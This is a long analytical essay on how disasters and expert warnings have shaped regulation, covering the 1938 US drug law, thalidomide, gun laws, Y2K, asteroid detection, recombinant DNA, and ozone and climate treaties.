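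David Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the first version of the bill, recounted its history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* soon after it passed. He admitted to being a biased judge. Rexford Tugwell, an official in the Department of Agriculture, started work on the bill in early 1933, and Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced it that June. Makers of patent medicines fought it, as did apple growers and publishers who feared losing advertising revenue. Women's organisations kept pressing for it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not legally spend money on lobbying, so it assembled an exhibition of dangerous and fraudulent products, which a columnist named the "Chamber of Horrors". The Senate passed versions of the bill in 1935 and March 1937, but the House had not acted on the second when the poisonings occurred.

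The deaths hastened the final vote, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine 1981), an article in the FDA's magazine. They also changed the bill. Cavers thought it quite possible that the disaster would have happened even under the earlier versions, which would have made it easier to seize a dangerous drug but did not require a company to test it before selling it. Massengill's pharmacist had checked the elixir only for appearance, flavour and fragrance, although animal tests or a search of the published literature would have revealed that the solvent was lethal. After the deaths, Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman each proposed that the government review the safety of new drugs before they went on sale, and Congress added Chapman's clause to the pending bill.

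The clause addressed that particular harm about as well as a law can. It acted on the exact step that had failed, and the tests it required were a small burden compared with 105 deaths.

The deaths changed other parts of the bill much less. In early 1938, with the poisonings still recent, Congress left the policing of drug advertisements to the Federal Trade Commission, whose usual penalty was an order not to repeat the offence. That June the House accepted a provision, written to please apple growers, that would have let any of more than 80 district courts block a food regulation nationwide, though negotiators from the two chambers later weakened it. There is also little sign of the outcry on which the tragedy narrative depends. Cavers could find only one front-page mention of the bill in the New York Times in five years, and he suspected that few Americans knew it had passed.

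Congress could pass a broad law in 1938 because a bill was already waiting and had backers. The deaths explain the law's most important clause, the safety review, and probably its timing. If the elixir had appeared in 1932, Congress might have passed a narrow rule on new drugs, or nothing. Cavers believed that some law was coming anyway, since even the industries expected one and were mainly trying to weaken it. Without the deaths, that law would probably have lacked the safety review. Kingdon's account of policy windows fits this history well, except that the deaths also changed the bill itself.

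### Thalidomide

The next American overhaul of drug law also followed a stalled attempt. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on drug prices in 1959, but by the summer of 1962 his opponents had removed much of his bill. By then thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for nausea in pregnancy, had caused thousands of severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. Few of the victims were American, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence that it was safe. The Washington Post reported her refusal and the children's injuries in July 1962, and Congress passed Kefauver's amendments unanimously that autumn.

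This time the law matched the disaster less closely. The amendments' best-known requirement was that companies prove that their drugs work, but thalidomide did work as a sedative, and the 1938 law was what had protected Americans. Other parts of the amendments answered the danger more directly. A new drug could no longer go on sale automatically if the FDA failed to object within a fixed period, and companies had to meet stricter rules when testing unapproved drugs on patients. Thalidomide's American distributor had supplied it to more than a thousand doctors in the name of such trials. Almost nothing remained of Kefauver's original aim, which was to lower prices.

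Economists dispute whether the proof-of-efficacy rule was useful effort. In 1973 Sam Peltzman estimated that the amendments had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the market, and that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Other economists answered that the decline had begun earlier and had several causes. In either case, sympathy for the injured children built support for a proposal that reformers had designed for another problem, and it didn't show whether the proposal was good.

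### The same victims, opposite laws

The sulfanilamide deaths pointed to one remedy that hardly anyone could oppose in principle. Mass shootings in the United States have equally visible victims, but people disagree about the remedy. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin (2020) compared about 25 years of gun legislation in states that had just had a mass shooting and states that had not. A single mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced in the state over the next year by 15 per cent, and by more when it received more news coverage. Per death, mass shootings had about 80 times as much effect on the number of bills as other gun homicides.

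Most bills fail, and the laws that passed depended on which party controlled the legislature. In Republican-controlled legislatures, a mass shooting roughly doubled the number of laws loosening gun restrictions in the next year. The researchers found no significant effect on the number of laws enacted by Democratic-controlled legislatures, and no significant increase overall in laws tightening restrictions.

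The null result for Democratic legislatures is less secure than the finding that Republican ones passed more laws loosening gun restrictions. Mass shootings are rare, so the study could miss a moderate effect, and it counts a minor amendment the same as a sweeping reform. Connecticut, for example, tightened its gun laws substantially within four months of the killing of 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook school in 2012. After a shooting, legislators who see the danger as armed criminals facing unarmed victims will want more people to carry guns, and those who see it as easy access to guns will want fewer. The deaths don't establish which view is right, and loosening and tightening the same rule can't both save lives.

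The factor of 80 also suggests that attention is poorly targeted. Mass shootings cause well under 1 per cent of American gun deaths, and a law designed to prevent them may do little about suicides and ordinary homicides, which make up nearly all the rest. Such a law could still help if it also prevented some of those deaths, as a general restriction on access to guns might.

### Disasters that change little

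Floods and earthquakes often lead to no reform, even though their victims are not a subject of political dispute. Daniel Nohrstedt and colleagues (2021) studied 85 countries over eight years to see whether those with more frequent or severe disasters did more to reduce the risk of future ones. They measured severity by deaths, economic losses and the number of people affected. After allowing for national income, the type of hazard and how strong each country's policies already were, they found that neither frequency nor severity was generally associated with better policy.

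The policy scores came from governments' own reports on their progress under a United Nations agreement. A government may report its failings more honestly after a disaster, which would hide some real improvement. An average effect of zero could also include large effects in a few places, and Nohrstedt and colleagues found that countries with similar disasters made very different amounts of progress. Still, if deaths regularly produced reform on their own, the average across 85 countries should have shown some effect.

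One reason may be that victims have to reach the news before they can move anyone. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg (2007) examined about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002 to see which ones received American government relief. Worse disasters tend to get both more coverage and more aid, so to isolate the effect of coverage, they looked at what else was in the news. The Olympic Games, for instance, take up time on television news but don't affect how deadly an earthquake abroad is.

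Disasters that coincided with the Olympics or other big stories were less likely to get coverage and less likely to get relief. A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many casualties to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day. Because the timing had nothing to do with need, this is much stronger evidence that coverage influences relief than a simple correlation between the two would be. But the evidence concerns emergency aid, which an official can grant within days. A law that takes five years to pass should depend less on one week's news coverage.

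Coverage also varied with the kind of disaster. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a food shortage had to kill nearly 40,000 people to have the same chance of appearing on American television news as a volcanic eruption that killed one. An eruption has a date and a place and makes good pictures. Hunger kills over months, often through infections that a weakened body can't resist, so a reporter may have trouble identifying who died of it.

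### Victims whom nobody can point to

That difficulty lies in attribution, the judgement by the public and officials that a particular hazard caused a particular harm. Even front-page coverage of a grieving family will not focus attention on a hazard that nobody blames for the death.

Suppose that air pollution raises deaths from heart disease in a city from 10,000 a year to 10,200. The pollution has killed 200 people, more than the elixir did. But the chance that it caused any given one of the 10,200 deaths is only about 2 per cent, and no doctor can tell which 200 it caused. The annual total would typically vary by about 100 through chance, so officials could mistake the increase for normal variation. Smoke from the coal burned to replace Germany's nuclear power kills in this way, as did lead from petrol, and researchers had to infer both sets of deaths from statistics.

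An injury is much easier to trace to its cause when it is otherwise rare and soon follows exposure. The elixir met both conditions, because patients fell ill within days of taking a product from a single manufacturer. Thalidomide met only the first. The limb defects were so unusual that a cluster of them needed an explanation, but they appeared months after the mother had taken the pills, and the drug stayed on sale in West Germany for about four years.

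Victims are even harder to recognize when a product kills by replacing effective treatment. Cavers described Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold as a treatment for diabetes. The extract itself was harmless, but a diabetic who took it instead of insulin would die. The family would blame diabetes, and when the government prosecuted the maker, the jury acquitted him. An amendment that the Senate adopted in 1935 would have let FDA officials seize a falsely labelled medicine in many places at once only if it was "imminently dangerous" to health. Cavers pointed out that this would have protected nearly all quack remedies, because few of them injured anyone directly.

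People whose deaths will be visible only in statistics also can't organise, because they don't know they are among the victims. People with AIDS knew from their diagnosis, and many lived long enough to campaign. Families who have sued over deaths linked to chatbots know who died, but they still have to show that the software caused the death.

Governments can sometimes avoid having to prove harm in each case by setting a standard. In the 1930s growers sprayed apples with lead and arsenic, which left residue on the fruit. FDA officials set limits on the residue, but when a grower contested a seizure, the officials had to convince a jury that the tiny amount on those apples was dangerous. Cavers reported that this was exceedingly difficult. The drafters of the new law wanted to give the limits legal force, so that the government would have to prove only that the fruit exceeded them. The apple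 growers understood the effect this would have, so they fought hard over the power of courts to overturn the limits.

The safety review for new drugs similarly removed the need for a victim by requiring the company to produce evidence before the first sale. Kelsey could begin holding back thalidomide in 1960, before anyone had linked it to birth defects, because the application did not contain enough evidence of safety.

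## Can a technical hazard that has hurt nobody attract well-targeted effort?

Congress required safety reviews of new drugs only after the elixir deaths. Three other hazards drew a response though they had killed nobody: a fault in the way computers stored dates, asteroids that might hit the Earth, and bacteria to which biologists had added foreign genes. Specialists had to persuade others of each danger, which was known mainly from calculations and laboratory tests.

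### The year 2000 fault

Computer storage was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers wrote years with two digits. The habit lasted for decades, so many programs would read 2000 as 1900. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), a lecture by a software engineer who had led the consultancy Deloitte's work on the problem, describes some early signs. In 1992, for instance, a 104-year-old American woman received an invitation to join an infant class because she was born in "88".

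Anyone who doubted the Y2K fault could test for it by setting a clock forward. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. When a Swedish utility tried it on a nuclear reactor's computers in 1998, the computers shut the reactor down. No one was hurt, but managers could see a specific failure in their own buildings, which most warnings about the future cannot show them.

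The repair was tedious but well understood, and its deadline was fixed. Programmers could rewrite every date with four digits, or they could leave the data alone and have the program treat 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. The second method, called windowing, was cheaper but only postponed the problem.

Governments were late to take up the year 2000 computer problem. President Clinton created a council to coordinate the American response in February 1998, under John Koskinen, and about 120 countries sent representatives to a United Nations meeting that December. The council and the meeting mostly served to share information and apply pressure. Computer owners made and paid for the repairs, partly because their auditors insisted. According to Thomas, most audit firms had warned clients by 1997 that they could not approve the accounts without proof that essential systems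 would keep working.

Nobody kept a common set of accounts for Y2K spending. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put American spending at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. Worldwide estimates ranged from Koskinen's $200 billion to a journalist's $500 billion. When the date arrived, some credit card machines rejected valid cards and a few monitoring systems failed, but there was no serious disruption anywhere.

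### Was the money wasted?

In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2004) argued that most of the work done to prevent Y2K computer failures was unnecessary. Italy's official Y2K committee did not meet until February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, yet neither suffered much. Many small American businesses were also unprepared and had no trouble. Quiggin thought most organisations should have chosen to "fix on failure", repairing systems only when they broke, and done advance work only on a few critical systems.

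He also argued that people could have known this in time. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35 per cent of failures would occur during 1999, as organisations entered their 2000 financial year and programs began to handle later dates, which implied about twice as many failures in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, he concluded that the best forecast for 2000 was also none. The weakness of this argument is that many of the systems that met the new dates first had already been repaired, so their good record is weaker evidence about unrepaired systems.

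The comparison between countries is also less clear than it looks. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which had coordinated the work and had an interest in defending it, divided each country's 1999 spending by its number of telephone lines, a rough measure of its reliance on computers. Thomas quotes the results as $195 a line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela, so Italy had spent a substantial amount. But the index covers only one year, and American organisations had started much earlier. Dividing the full American spending of $100 billion by the same index's 172 million lines gives about $580 a line, six times the Italian figure for 1999. However, Bulgaria spent only $2 a line and had no disaster either.

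Koskinen's explanation, in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), was that poorer countries had fewer digital systems to fail and that late starters learned from early ones. Repairs did become much cheaper. They cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, and forecasters expected more than $4 by 1998, but automated tools cut the price to a few cents. Quiggin replied that if waiting was so cheap, Australia should have waited too. His argument is hard to answer for small firms but weaker for a large bank with millions of lines of code. The American government, which began its coordinated work in 1995, was still repairing systems in mid-1999. And if everyone had waited, nobody would have paid for the tools that lowered the price of repairs.

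Much of the excess spending probably went on embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and factory machines. The Senate committee reported that forecasters in late 1998 and early 1999 expected 2 to 3 per cent of them to fail. Testing at the end of 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001 per cent, which would make the forecasts at least 2,000 times too high. Koskinen said that it took about a year of tests to establish that lifts were safe. The first tests were useful, but repeating them in every building afterwards added very little knowledge.

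Fixing on failure works only if somebody notices the failure. Thomas describes a computer system in nine British hospitals that began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women in January 2000. It gave more than 150 of them wrong results in tests for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk did not get further tests. Nobody realised until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

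Quiggin's account of why so few people objected is persuasive even if he overstated the waste. The incentives he describes resemble those behind action bias. Managers who waited risked blame for any breakdown, perhaps in court, while those who paid for every check could take credit if January passed without trouble. Suppliers and consultants gained from the work, so the industry closest to the hazard had good reason to encourage the surge.

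The market research firm International Data Corporation estimated that exaggeration caused $70 billion of unnecessary spending worldwide, about 22 per cent of the $320 billion it estimated was spent in total, Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald. The chairman of New Zealand's readiness commission rejected the method because it relied on countries such as Bulgaria and Vietnam. No government settled how much was wasted. According to Computerworld's *Congress* (2000), a House subcommittee decided, without investigating the question, that the federal money had not been wasted.

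American spending came to about 1 per cent of one year's national output, so it would have paid for itself by preventing, for example, a 10 per cent fall in output lasting five weeks. It seems plausible that leaving bank and payroll systems unrepaired would have caused a loss that large, but implausible that skipping the last round of checks on harmless machines would have. The surge in spending was therefore well targeted where it repaired critical systems, but too much went to checking harmless ones.

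### Asteroids

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid had ended the age of the dinosaurs. They had found a layer of clay from that time that was rich in iridium, a metal much more common in asteroids than in the Earth's crust. The proposal gave scientists a reason to take impacts seriously, but few people were looking for asteroids that might hit the Earth. By 1990 astronomers knew of only 134 near-Earth asteroids, according to the World Economic Forum's *This is how many asteroids fly past earth* (2021).

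In July 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark scars, some wider than the Earth. A House committee asked NASA that year for a programme to find asteroids more than a kilometre across, and in 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of them within ten years. The size was well chosen because an asteroid that large could do damage worldwide if it hit the Earth, there were only about a thousand to find, and existing types of telescope could see them.

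NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) reports that astronomers have found 874 large near-Earth asteroids and that about 50 remain to be found, which makes the search roughly 95 per cent complete. For its first dozen years, the search cost only about $4 million a year. It reduces expected harm because people warned of an impact decades ahead may be able to prevent it or leave the area, and because they need not prepare if the search finds no impact coming.

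Smaller asteroids show how much the price mattered. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of those at least 140 metres across, large enough to devastate a region, by 2020. It provided no money for the task. Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, an article for the Planetary Society, which lobbies for this work, traces the budget:

| Fiscal year | Spending on planetary defence |
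|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7 million |
| 2012 | $20.4 million |
| 2014 | $40.5 million |
| 2016 | $50 million |
| 2018 | $76 million |
| 2019 | $157 million |

The case for finding asteroids was the same in 2012 as in 2005. Dreier thinks the money came because the search had begun to serve other purposes. The Obama administration wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid, and later to drag a small one into orbit around the Moon, so NASA needed suitable targets. Congress then paid for a mission to test deflection before NASA had formally asked for it. Dreier suspects Congress did so because the Maryland laboratory in charge had no other planetary missions coming up. Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs work in much the same way.

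Victims seem to have had little influence on funding for asteroid searches. In February 2013 an asteroid about 18 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia, injuring around 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. NASA's search budget doubled the following year, but Dreier points out that the White House had decided on the increase before the explosion.

The larger budget produced many more discoveries. Astronomers knew about 1,000 near-Earth asteroids in 2000 and 15,000 in 2016, and ESA's NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) puts the total at 43,227. That total overstates progress, since most recent discoveries are small. By August 2025, five years after Congress's deadline for finding 90 per cent of the asteroids over 140 metres, astronomers had found about 45 per cent. NASA is relying on NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, to find most of the rest. According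 to NASA Office of Inspector General's *Assessing NASA's Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets*, the telescope is due to launch in 2028 and is expected to need another 10 to 12 years to reach 90 per cent.

Asteroid deflection has had one successful test. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes. The mission cost about $314 million, according to figures in Dreier's table, some of which were projections. A European spacecraft, Hera, reached the pair in November 2026, and its first pictures show a crater that spans the whole width of Dimorphos.

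The test also shows why the search has to come first. DART changed the asteroid's speed by about 2.7 millimetres a second. The same change to a similar asteroid orbiting the Sun would shift its position by roughly 250 kilometres a year, partly because each orbit would take slightly more or less time. At that rate, moving it by the radius of the Earth would take about 25 years. A heavier spacecraft, or several, could move it that far sooner, but The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that no means of deflection was ready for use.

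### The alarm over 2024 YR4

The warning system had its first real trial in 2025. In December 2024, a NASA-funded telescope had found an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that might hit the Earth in December 2032. The probability of impact passed 1 per cent on 27 January. Two days later, the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The probability rose above 3 per cent and then fell almost to zero.

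The asteroid's course stayed the same while estimates of its orbit improved. Early observations gave only a rough orbit, so its possible positions in 2032 formed a long band that crossed the Earth. New observations shortened the band while the Earth was still inside it, so the Earth took up a larger share of the band and the calculated risk rose. The risk disappeared once the band no longer touched the Earth. An impact with the Moon remained possible for another year, with a probability of 4.3 per cent according to *Un asteroide de 60 metros volverá a acercarse en 2032* (Parolari, 2026). Observations by the James Webb telescope in February 2026 ruled out an impact with either the Earth or the Moon for at least a century, according to *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026).

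Astronomers handled the alarm over 2024 YR4 well, but it did not bring a surge of effort. The asteroid is about 61 metres across, large enough to wreck a city but well below the size that Congress told NASA to look for. Within months of the alarm, the Trump administration proposed cutting NASA's science budget, which includes asteroid detection, by 47 per cent, according to Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder*. The inspector general found that NASA's planetary defence office had one full-time federal employee, and that NASA projected the office's funding would fall sharply after 2027.

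### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Herbert Boyer, Stanley Cohen and their colleagues published a simple way to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA that many laboratories would soon be able to use.

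In a letter published in *Science* in July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen, asked biologists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that put DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to prepare rules. No laboratory is known to have broken the pause. People who want to slow AI development often cite this pause, but it was easier to organise than most because few laboratories could yet do the work, their leaders knew one another, and many of them depended on NIH grants.

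In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. These included physical containment, such as sealed cabinets and laboratories with lower air pressure than the corridor outside, and biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Nobody had a suitable strain at the time, and Roy Curtiss at the University of Alabama took about a year to develop one. The NIH turned the scheme into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment and a ban on the experiments that seemed most dangerous.

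The response needed little new public money. Its main drawbacks were that it delayed research and made laboratories more expensive, but neither held the field back for long, since bacteria were making human insulin by 1978. It is much less clear whether the response prevented any harm, because the absence of an epidemic proves little either way. To test the original fear, NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed its rules substantially from 1979, and within a few years most experiments were exempt.

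The scientists who had asked for the rules thought this was how precaution should work, with strict rules at first that were relaxed as people learned more. But Susan Wright's history *Molecular Politics* (1994) argues that the evidence for relaxing the rules was narrower than scientists claimed, and that they were also trying to head off legislation and keep up with foreign and commercial competitors. In 1977 Congress considered more than a dozen bills to regulate the research. Biologists lobbied hard against strict controls, and none of the bills passed. The mouse experiments answer part of Wright's criticism, because they tested a specific danger and could have confirmed it, but they could not show that every other combination of genes was safe.

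Another complaint is that the organisers restricted the meeting to laboratory accidents and kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. This made agreement possible in four days, but it also meant that specialists had decided, largely among themselves, which dangers counted. At least one of the omitted dangers was real, because the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to make weapons with the new methods. Biologists at a conference could hardly have stopped that programme. But the guidelines were never meant to address it, and their success against accidents is not evidence that they would work against deliberate misuse.

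### Hard to dispute or cheap to address?

The year 2000 date fault was hard to dispute, at least in its basic form, because any owner could test for it. Repairs were expensive, but organisations paid for them because each would suffer if its own systems failed, so the work did not depend on a government or on public sympathy. Biologists, by contrast, disagreed about whether recombinant DNA posed any danger, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon came to regret the restrictions. A short pause disrupted their work so little that most of them could accept it without settling the argument.

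Asteroids allow a closer comparison, since the science was equally secure for large and medium-sized ones. NASA nearly completed its search for large asteroids, which cost $4 million a year, but missed the target Congress had set in law for medium-sized ones, which needed a space telescope. It seems that agreement on a hazard was enough to produce a goal, but that funding depended on a low cost or some other benefit to the people who controlled the budget.

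All three hazards had a remedy that specialists already understood or could develop quickly, and none of the remedies met organised resistance from an industry defending a product, whereas the ozone treaty did. Control also lay with people close to the hazard, namely the owners of the computers, one office at NASA, and the few laboratories that could splice genes. But experts got a response in all three cases, and other hazards with the same advantages may have been ignored, so these cases can't show how often such advantages are enough.

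A small group can act quickly, but it also decides what the problem is, and it may have few allies once attention has passed. Having few allies did not matter for the date fault, because most of the work was over after the deadline. But the search for asteroids will take until about 2040 on the inspector general's timetable, and it needs funding every year until then.

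## Must scientists agree before governments act well?

Biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments without agreeing that they were dangerous, partly because they gave up so little by pausing. Protecting the ozone layer meant giving up more, including products that earned billions of dollars. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to cool refrigerators, expand insulating foam, clean electronic parts and propel deodorant from spray cans. Countries have since almost completely stopped making them. Scientists have studied carbon dioxide, the main gas behind climate change, for much longer than CFCs, yet the world releases far more of it than it did in 1990.

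People usually give three reasons why governments responded differently to ozone depletion and climate change: scientists agreed about ozone, industry had a cheap substitute, and the main producers stood to gain from a ban. These conditions did not all arise at the same time, so the order of events helps to separate their effects. Comparing the two hazards also helps, because they are otherwise alike. Both come from long-lived gases that spread around the world, so delay is hard to undo and no country can solve either problem alone.

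### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from much of the sun's ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then repeat the process, destroying thousands of ozone molecules. Researchers had already linked ozone loss to skin cancer.

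Nobody had yet observed CFCs depleting the ozone layer, and DuPont, the largest producer, told senators that the hypothesis was pure speculation. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) recounts that American consumers still cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the EPA banned CFCs in most spray cans. American production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95 per cent. The ban cost little because pump sprays, roll-on deodorants and cans that used butane already existed.

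European governments had access to the same research and substitutes, but their response was mostly symbolic. Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs, and its government listened closely to the producer Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). Producers' interests explain the difference between the American and European responses better than science or substitutes do, though the European public was also less worried. American producers had also opposed the spray-can ban but failed to stop it.

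The National Academy of Sciences had predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16 per cent, but its reports of 1982 and 1983 lowered the estimate to 2 to 4 per cent. American negotiators said in 1982 that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known this in 1977. From 1983 the United States nevertheless asked other countries to copy its ban, which would cost the United States almost nothing more, but the Europeans refused.

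In March 1985 more than 20 countries signed the Vienna Convention, in which they promised to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957, a loss that became known as the ozone hole. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. The United States had wanted a 95 per cent cut, and the European Community had wanted a freeze. The treaty gave poorer countries ten more years and restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

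### What scientists still disputed

When diplomats signed the treaty, scientists had not settled what caused the ozone hole. Their models had predicted gradual thinning over many decades and missed the sudden collapse over Antarctica. Some researchers blamed chlorine from industry, and others suspected natural causes. Measurements from aircraft found chlorine monoxide, a product of the ozone-destroying reaction, inside the hole. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of DuPont's part in the treaty, reports that these results came out just after the signing.

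Forecasts for the rest of the world were uncertain too. In the notes to *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas counted at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 light-driven processes in the stratosphere, but most models included about 150 or fewer of them. The forecasts also depended on future sales. The projected harm to health was 90 per cent greater if CFC emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year than if they grew by 1.2 per cent.

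In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists assembled by NASA and other agencies, settled part of the dispute. It concluded that man-made chlorine was mainly responsible for the Antarctic ozone loss. It also found that ozone over the middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent between 1969 and 1986. The panel was less sure what had caused this decline, and wrote that CFCs and other gases might account for all or part of it. It rejected earlier satellite reports of a much faster global loss because researchers had adjusted incorrectly for a deteriorating part on the instruments.

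Later writers get parts of this history wrong, in opposite directions. Sunstein lists the 1988 panel among the assessments that prepared the way for the Montreal negotiations, although the panel reported six months after the negotiations ended. Reiner Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, writes that the panel agreed on the decline but not on its causes. This is true of the global decline, but the panel did agree on what caused the ozone hole.

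The negotiators did have evidence to act on, however. Scientists broadly accepted that chlorine could destroy ozone, and an international assessment in 1986 had concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large ozone losses. But there was not yet proof that CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone hole, which had alarmed the public.

### Why DuPont changed its position

In 1975 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant danger. It also warned that industries tied to CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. It resisted further limits until September 1986, when it endorsed a worldwide cap on production.

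By then CFCs were no longer very profitable. The collapse of aerosol sales had left American producers with too many factories, and prices had barely outpaced inflation for more than a decade. According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), DuPont had spent some $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s. The company then dropped the research because the candidates were either toxic or too expensive to compete. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, so customers would switch only if governments restricted the old product. If governments did so, DuPont would have an advantage, because the new chemicals were hard to make and few rivals could afford the factories.

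Most customers could bear the higher price because the chemical was a small part of the cost of what they sold. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a tenfold increase in the price of CFCs would add $18, or less than 4 per cent. Switching was therefore cheap even though the substitutes were expensive, so the common claim that industry had a cheap substitute is only half right. The main substitute for refrigerators was also not yet available, and DuPont did not expect to produce it commercially until the end of 1990.

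Science also influenced the decision. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began modelling the effects of rising CFC production and found significant ozone losses in almost every scenario. Steed also thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless industry acted. A treaty would at least bind European producers, which had gained market share after the American aerosol ban.

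DuPont's executives later said they had simply followed the evidence. McFarland was the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel, and less than a week after it reported, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. A company official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont had effectively made its choice in 1986, for commercial reasons as much as scientific ones. Their account is more convincing, because European producers could read the same research and resisted for longer. But DuPont's commercial interest in a treaty came partly from earlier science and regulation. The spray-can ban had made CFCs less profitable, and the substitutes would have had few buyers without the threat of further limits.

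### What Montreal and Kyoto seemed to offer

The Reagan administration was divided over the treaty until its Council of Economic Advisers compared the costs and benefits. The council found that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost, even on industry's estimates. Sunstein compares the EPA's figures for the United States with figures for the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer:

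| Effect on the United States | Montreal (billions of 1985 dollars) | Kyoto (billions of 1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of the treaty | 3,575 | 12 |
| Costs | 21 | 325 |
| Benefits of acting alone | 1,373 | About 0 |

These figures help explain why doubts about the science did not stop the Montreal treaty. Even if American officials had thought CFCs might be harmless, the treaty offered a gain of $3,575 billion for a cost of $21 billion, so it would have been worth signing if the chance that the EPA was right exceeded 0.6 per cent. On the Kyoto figures, the United States would have lost money under the protocol even if every climate scientist had been certain.

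The two sets of estimates are not strictly comparable. The EPA counted skin cancer deaths up to 2165 and discounted future benefits lightly. Sunstein acknowledges that a lower discount rate would greatly increase the estimated benefits of cutting greenhouse gases. He presents the figures as what influential people believed rather than as the truth. The EPA also overestimated what the 1987 treaty would achieve. Harry Slaper and colleagues calculated in 1996 that the treaty's limits alone would have let skin cancer rates roughly double by 2100. Later amendments, which ended CFC production instead of halving it, prevented most of that increase.

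Kyoto's estimated benefits were small mainly because the treaty was weak. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, since it set no limits for China, India or other developing countries. Their figures apply to that treaty and provide little evidence about the value of preventing climate change.

### Decades of agreement about the climate

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide could warm the Earth, and scientists began measuring the gas continuously in 1958. In 1988 governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the research. The IPCC found a "discernible human influence" on the climate in 1995. In 2001 it judged that people had likely caused most of the recent warming, and it raised this to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. In 2021 it called human influence unequivocal.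 Meanwhile, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60 per cent between 1990 and 2024.

Governments signed a framework convention on climate change in 1992, but at American insistence it contained no binding limits. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the economy or exempt developing countries from new commitments. The Kyoto Protocol exempted them, and President Clinton never submitted it to the Senate. In 1987, senators had voted 80 to 2 for aggressive action on ozone.

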